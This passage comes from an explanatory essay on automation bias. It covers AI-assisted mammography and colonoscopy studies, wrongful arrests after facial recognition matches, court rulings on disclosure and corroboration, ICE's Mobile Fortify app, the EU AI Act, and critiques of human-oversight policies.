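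MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one area of Sweden, where radiologists recalled only about 2% of women. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans. The trial therefore provides little evidence about inexperienced readers, who were the most easily misled in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. It also has no results on deaths from breast cancer.

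Pesapane recalls computer-aided detection, an earlier technology that also marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. The evidence from MASAI is much better than the evidence for computer-aided detection was when its use spread, but another large trial would be valuable. In November 2026 the NHS began recruiting nearly 700,000 women for such a trial. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most scans.

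AI can also be used to select patients for further tests. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial among women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan. The comparison tests the value of the MRI more than the accuracy of the AI. Deferring to the AI is less dangerous here, because the MRI provides new evidence. A score that is wrongly high leads to an unnecessary scan, which can then show that the woman is healthy.

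### Whether skills fade

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

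The two periods involved different patients, and other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of searching less carefully because they expected the software to point things out. Either way, the patients they examined without AI were worse off.

Nobody has shown that using AI makes radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it, and MASAI was poorly suited to detect such an effect. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so they kept practising both ways of reading. If using AI had made them worse at reading alone, the control group's results would have been worse, and the AI would have looked better than it was. A screening programme could check for this by having radiologists do some sessions without AI, with known cancers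 mixed in, and comparing their results from year to year.

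## Rules against acting on a match alone

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists had to search each scan before they could see the AI's marks. Police departments mostly rely on a simpler safeguard, a written rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule when its officers arrested Robert Dillon. Florence, Kentucky, also had one, and a federal judge has issued an unusually blunt ruling over an arrest there.

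### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

According to the legal news site Diario Judicial, which gives the fullest account, Detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a still from the footage through facial recognition software. The software linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer decided that the profile was Osorio's but did not record why. In the court file's images, both men are Black and have facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differ.

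Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the video and seen that the men matched. Police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, on 9 January 2025. He was in custody until he made bail on 24 January, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case on 7 May because he could show that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was in the bank. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, but that was the year of the incident at the bank.)

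Florence's policy said that a match was for guidance and could not establish probable cause without further investigation. No emergency excused skipping that investigation. The man had obtained no money, and more than four months passed before the arrest, which was enough time to call an employer.

### What the Kentucky ruling decides

Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case in his favour on the written pleadings. Meredith refused on 6 November 2026, holding that the Fourth Amendment forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime.

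Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity for now. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and Kilmer argued that no earlier case had banned arrests based only on facial recognition. Meredith replied that earlier cases already barred officers from relying on untrustworthy evidence and from recklessly misleading the judge who issues a warrant. Even without those cases, he thought any reasonable officer would know that more investigation was needed. He gave the example of a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes on the street and then tells a court that his "investigative tools" found the robber.

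The ruling comes early in the case, when a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. Evidence may show that Kilmer did more than Osorio alleges, and Kilmer could still win immunity later. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

It also leaves open whether an officer's own comparison of the faces counts as corroboration. Kilmer said he had compared them himself. Osorio says the sworn statement was false or misleading, which is easy to believe given how different the men looked. But people who are falsely matched usually do resemble the suspect, and in those cases an officer could truthfully swear that the faces matched.

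The Magic 8 Ball comparison understates how accurate the software can be. The toy's answer carries no information, while a good algorithm with a clear picture and a strict threshold can be right more than 99% of the time. Probable cause requires much less than that; the US Supreme Court describes it as a "fair probability" and has declined to put a number on it. So a match could in principle justify an arrest, but only if the officer knows how the search was set up and how often it goes wrong, and tells the judge. Kilmer's complaint did not mention facial recognition, and that omission is a better ground for the ruling than the comparison with a toy.

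Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023 and held her for 10 hours for a crime she had not committed. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Besides the facial recognition match, police had the victim's identification of her in a photo line-up. If courts accept a line-up that follows a face search as separate evidence, police can comply with the rule against relying on a match alone without learning much more about the suspect.

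### How often police break the rule

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

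This figure is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that made one careless arrest and fifty careful ones counts the same as one that never checks. Because some records were incomplete, the true share among the 40 departments that shared records could be anywhere from 38% (15 departments), if the other 17 all followed the rule, to 80% (32 departments), if none of them did. Even 38% is a poor result, since most of these departments had written the rule themselves.

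Florence was one of the 15. Its police had arrested four people on uncorroborated matches, and one of them had pleaded guilty to theft by the time the article appeared. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said officers must be allowed to use common sense in identifying suspects. A few months later, the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) published a policy for police agencies with much the same rule Florence already had.

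Officers can satisfy the wording of such a rule and still arrest someone on a match, as happened in St. Louis. The policy there describes results as "nonscientific" and says they should not be the sole basis for any decision. In 2021 a detective investigating an assault on a security guard searched about 250,000 mugshots for a man whose hood and surgical mask partly hid his face. The search returned Christopher Gatlin as one of the candidates. Officers then showed a line-up to the guard, who had a brain injury and had told them he remembered almost nothing.

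The guard put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective who knew which photograph was the suspect's encouraged the guard to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and the guard changed his choice to Gatlin. The case then appeared to have two pieces of evidence, the match and the guard's identification. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video of the line-up and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify anybody.

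The county police say that they train officers to find independent evidence and that supervisors review these cases. Investigators can be good at finding such evidence. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal agents used facial recognition but also collected phone location data and social media posts, and the cases led to more than 1,200 convictions. But the agents had far more money and attention for those cases than a transit detective has for an assault.

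### What Detroit agreed to

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family over watches stolen from a boutique. They held him overnight before showing him pictures from the shop's cameras, and he told them, "No, this is not me" (Jones 2026, in *The Face of Criminality*). Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner at the state police, had picked him from hundreds of photographs that the software returned. She later testified that she "loved" the pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips, but a search for similar faces will always return people with similar features. The FBI's examiners had made a comparable mistake when they counted the details that matched Brandon Mayfield's print.

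Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must have independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone identified by facial recognition. Officers also may not put a person in a line-up based on a match alone. The city promised training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so an officer who violates it creates a legal problem for the city, which may not be true of an officer who violates an ordinary department policy.

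The line-up clause would have mattered to Jalil Richardson, who spent 86 days in custody over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville. The software rated him an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work. The only other step police are known to have taken was showing a line-up to the witness and his brother, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that the match was the deciding factor. But the brother's viewing added little, because whatever made Richardson look like the seller to one brother would probably do the same for the other.

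There is little evidence on whether the settlement has worked. Insurance Journal reports that Detroit has changed how it uses the technology, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of its searches, arrests and solved crimes before and after the settlement. A lack of new reports of wrongful arrests would not show this soon that it has worked, since some wrongful arrests elsewhere took years to become public. The settlement also covers only Detroit. The Florida database that produced the Dillon match is open to 221 agencies, according to Biometric Update, and each has its own policy and supervisors.

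### Telling the court about the search

Judges can't enforce a rule about matches if they don't know police had a match. Hundreds of Americans have been arrested after a facial recognition match, and many never learned of the match because police seldom disclose the search, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). At the start of 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure.

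New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered it in June 2026, in the murder case of Tybear Miles. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in footage from a nearby camera as "Fat Daddy", and police searched for matches to the face in a picture from that man's Instagram page. Miles came eighth out of ten in one search, while five different photographs of him took the first five places in another.

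The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must hand over the software's name and maker, public information about its error rates and the original probe image, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026). They don't have to produce the source code unless the defence separately justifies the need for it. Justice Douglas Fasciale wrote the opinion, as well as the earlier one on TrueAllele's code.

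Disclosure can help either side. A jury that heard only about the eighth place might dismiss the search, but five photographs of the same man at the top of the results are good evidence that he was the person on Instagram, though not that he fired the gun. No witness identified him as the shooter, and the latest footage police showed the people they interviewed came from seven minutes before the murder.

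A murder case in Cleveland shows what a court gives up when it punishes police for hiding a facial recognition search. The killer's face was not visible on camera. Six days later, cameras elsewhere recorded a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk. Clearview's software returned eight photographs for him, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives obtained a warrant to search Tolbert's home without mentioning facial recognition or the other people in the results, and they found a gun.

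In January 2025 a judge in a US murder case compared a Clearview facial recognition match to a tip from an anonymous informant and threw out the evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. An appeals court reversed that order in September and sent the case back (ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*). By April 2026 prosecutors were appealing again (ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

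The comparison with a tip is sensible. Police may check an anonymous tip, but they need more before a judge will sign a warrant. If Tolbert is the killer, though, excluding the gun could let him go free. Full disclosure in the warrant application would have avoided that risk, because the judge would have either approved the search knowingly or sent the detectives back for more evidence.

### Mobile Fortify

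US immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people's faces in the street and search government records for a match. In 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, an agent could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was not a citizen.

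This is Thompson's report of what officials told him, not a published policy. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has called the app a lawful tool for verifying identity and says it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. A high threshold reduces false matches, but an official testified in an Oregon case that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman, so at least one must have been wrong.

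It is a mistake to decide beforehand that a birth certificate can never outweigh the app, even though the certificate usually has no photograph and the person holding it may not be the person named on it. Suppose the app wrongly flags 0.3% of people who are not in its database, the rate for leading algorithms in NIST's mugshot tests. Suppose also that agents scan 10,000 people who offer a birth certificate, of whom 20 are non-citizens who are in the database and are using somebody else's papers, and the other 9,980 are citizens who are not in it. The app would correctly flag about 20 people and wrongly flag about 30, so about 60% of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. The department's threshold may be stricter than the one in the test, but a phone picture taken in the street is usually worse than a mugshot.

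A 2023 Homeland Security directive barred the department's agencies from using facial recognition as the sole basis for an enforcement action. The Electronic Privacy Information Center alleges in a suit filed in July 2026 that the department rescinded the directive. Another plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, who had been observing agents in Minnesota, says that a Border Patrol agent stopped his car, walked up to her and told her that he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs allege that the department recorded observers and then retaliated, for example by cancelling their membership of programmes that speed up airport checks.

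Observers in Maine filed a similar suit in February. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from that case showing how ICE's data on a person can reach border screening systems. Both suits are mainly about privacy and free speech. The plaintiffs' complaint would be just as strong if the software correctly identified every observer, so neither case is likely to establish how often the app is wrong.

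Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports a plan to give the same tool to thousands of local officers. Officers whose departments treat a match as a lead would then be using an app from an agency that, if Thompson is right, treats a match as conclusive.

### European and American rules on machine output

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The act also forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on such a system's output.

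These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until as late as 2 December 2027. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match does the most harm, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps only if she can disagree with the first, so she should not know what the first decided. The act's word "separately" could require this, but the act doesn't say so explicitly. Adding reviewers, however many, would not have helped Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The match was correct, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day.

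In the United States, a committee of the federal courts has proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the existing standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule would be nearly the opposite of the British presumption that a computer was working properly. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, and the remaining steps mean the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

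Rule 707 would do little to prevent wrongful arrests, because evidence rules govern what a court hears at trial and do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. Osorio's case never reached trial. A New Jersey bill that ID Tech mentions would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, which is closer to where the mistakes happen.

### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

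Other remedies change the reviewer's task instead of telling the reviewer to be careful. The simplest is to hide the similarity scores, but in experiments with volunteers and fingerprint examiners, the scores had no detectable effect on whom people chose. Showing the score with the threshold and the error rate at that score would be better.

Shuffling the candidates has more support from the fingerprint research. But an examiner who has time for only part of a shuffled list may never reach the right person, so shuffling makes the most sense for short lists that someone will examine completely.

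A reviewer can also record her own judgment before seeing the output. This reduces overreliance but can increase underreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one in which they had to decide first. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion simply came with an explanation, though they liked the designs less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

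That second result fits Hua and colleagues' finding that volunteers, who also answered first, relied too little on the tool. So the value of deciding first depends on the reviewer's skill. It suits an experienced radiologist or a fingerprint examiner, who can mark the latent print before seeing any print to compare it with. An untrained officer judging two unfamiliar faces gains less, because his first answer is often wrong and he may defend it.

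All of these changes leave the reviewer judging the same faces, but requiring a different kind of evidence adds information. Suppose 45 of 1,000 candidates are culprits, as in the earlier search of 10 million people, and an officer accepts 90% of the culprits and 25% of the innocent people. The 25% comes from Howard's volunteers and is probably too low for real lookalikes. Suppose also that some fact unconnected with the face, such as the car from the earlier example, fits 90% of culprits and 1% of innocent people.

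| What police require before an arrest | Culprits arrested (of 45) | Innocent people arrested (of 955) |
|---|---|---|
| The match alone | 45 | 955 |
| One officer agrees that the faces match | 41 | 239 |
| Two officers agree, judging independently | 36 | 60 |
| One fact unconnected with the face | 41 | 10 |

In this example, requiring two officers to check each match independently, which is the best the European rule could achieve, would still lead to the arrest of more innocent people than guilty ones. Requiring a single outside fact works far better and misses fewer culprits. The example assumes that police can always look for such a fact, but in a street robbery by a stranger there may be no car, phone record or fingerprint. A strict rule would then leave free some robbers whom the software had correctly identified. That is a real drawback, but in most of the known wrongful arrests the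 missing check was easy, such as confirming an alibi or looking for a tattoo.

Requiring other evidence isn't enough if police can ignore evidence that contradicts the match. In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks on a match even though they had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that pointed to another suspect. They later paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. A good rule would require officers to list for the judge the evidence against a match as well as the evidence for it.

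### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms with the research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they follow bad advice, overrule good advice and are poor at telling which is which. The policies also do harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and letting the agency and the vendor blame whoever was supposed to supervise it.

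The sheriff's office that runs Florida's facial recognition database had a rule that its results are never matches, and it blamed Dillon's arrest on the people who used those results. Fifteen departments in the Post's survey had made arrests that broke a rule of this kind or that no such rule covered. A city council that approves a face search system because "a human makes the final decision" has learned very little about how many innocent people will be jailed because of it.

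One reply is that Green generalises too far, because people can sometimes supervise a tool well. The German and Swedish radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings and still found more cancers with its help, and a tenth of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied beat the risk tool they overruled. But researchers had to measure those decisions to learn this, and Green wants something close to that. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the tool suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public could then review the agency's case.

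A rule can also be useful even if officers break it. Florence's policy did not keep Osorio out of jail, but Meredith treated it as a warning that Kilmer had received and ignored, which helped Osorio's suit survive. Without the policy, Kilmer could more easily have said that he thought the software was good enough. This is a decent argument for keeping such rules, though it does more for people an officer might arrest later than for the first person arrested.

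Green's proposal depends on agencies testing themselves honestly, and the Post Office case shows that an organisation may not do so when the truth about its software would be expensive. An outside body could instead slip searches with known answers into a department's ordinary work and count how often detectives ask for a warrant. In some of these searches, the wanted person would be missing from the database and the top candidate would be a lookalike. The outside body would have to stop the planted cases before anyone signed a warrant.
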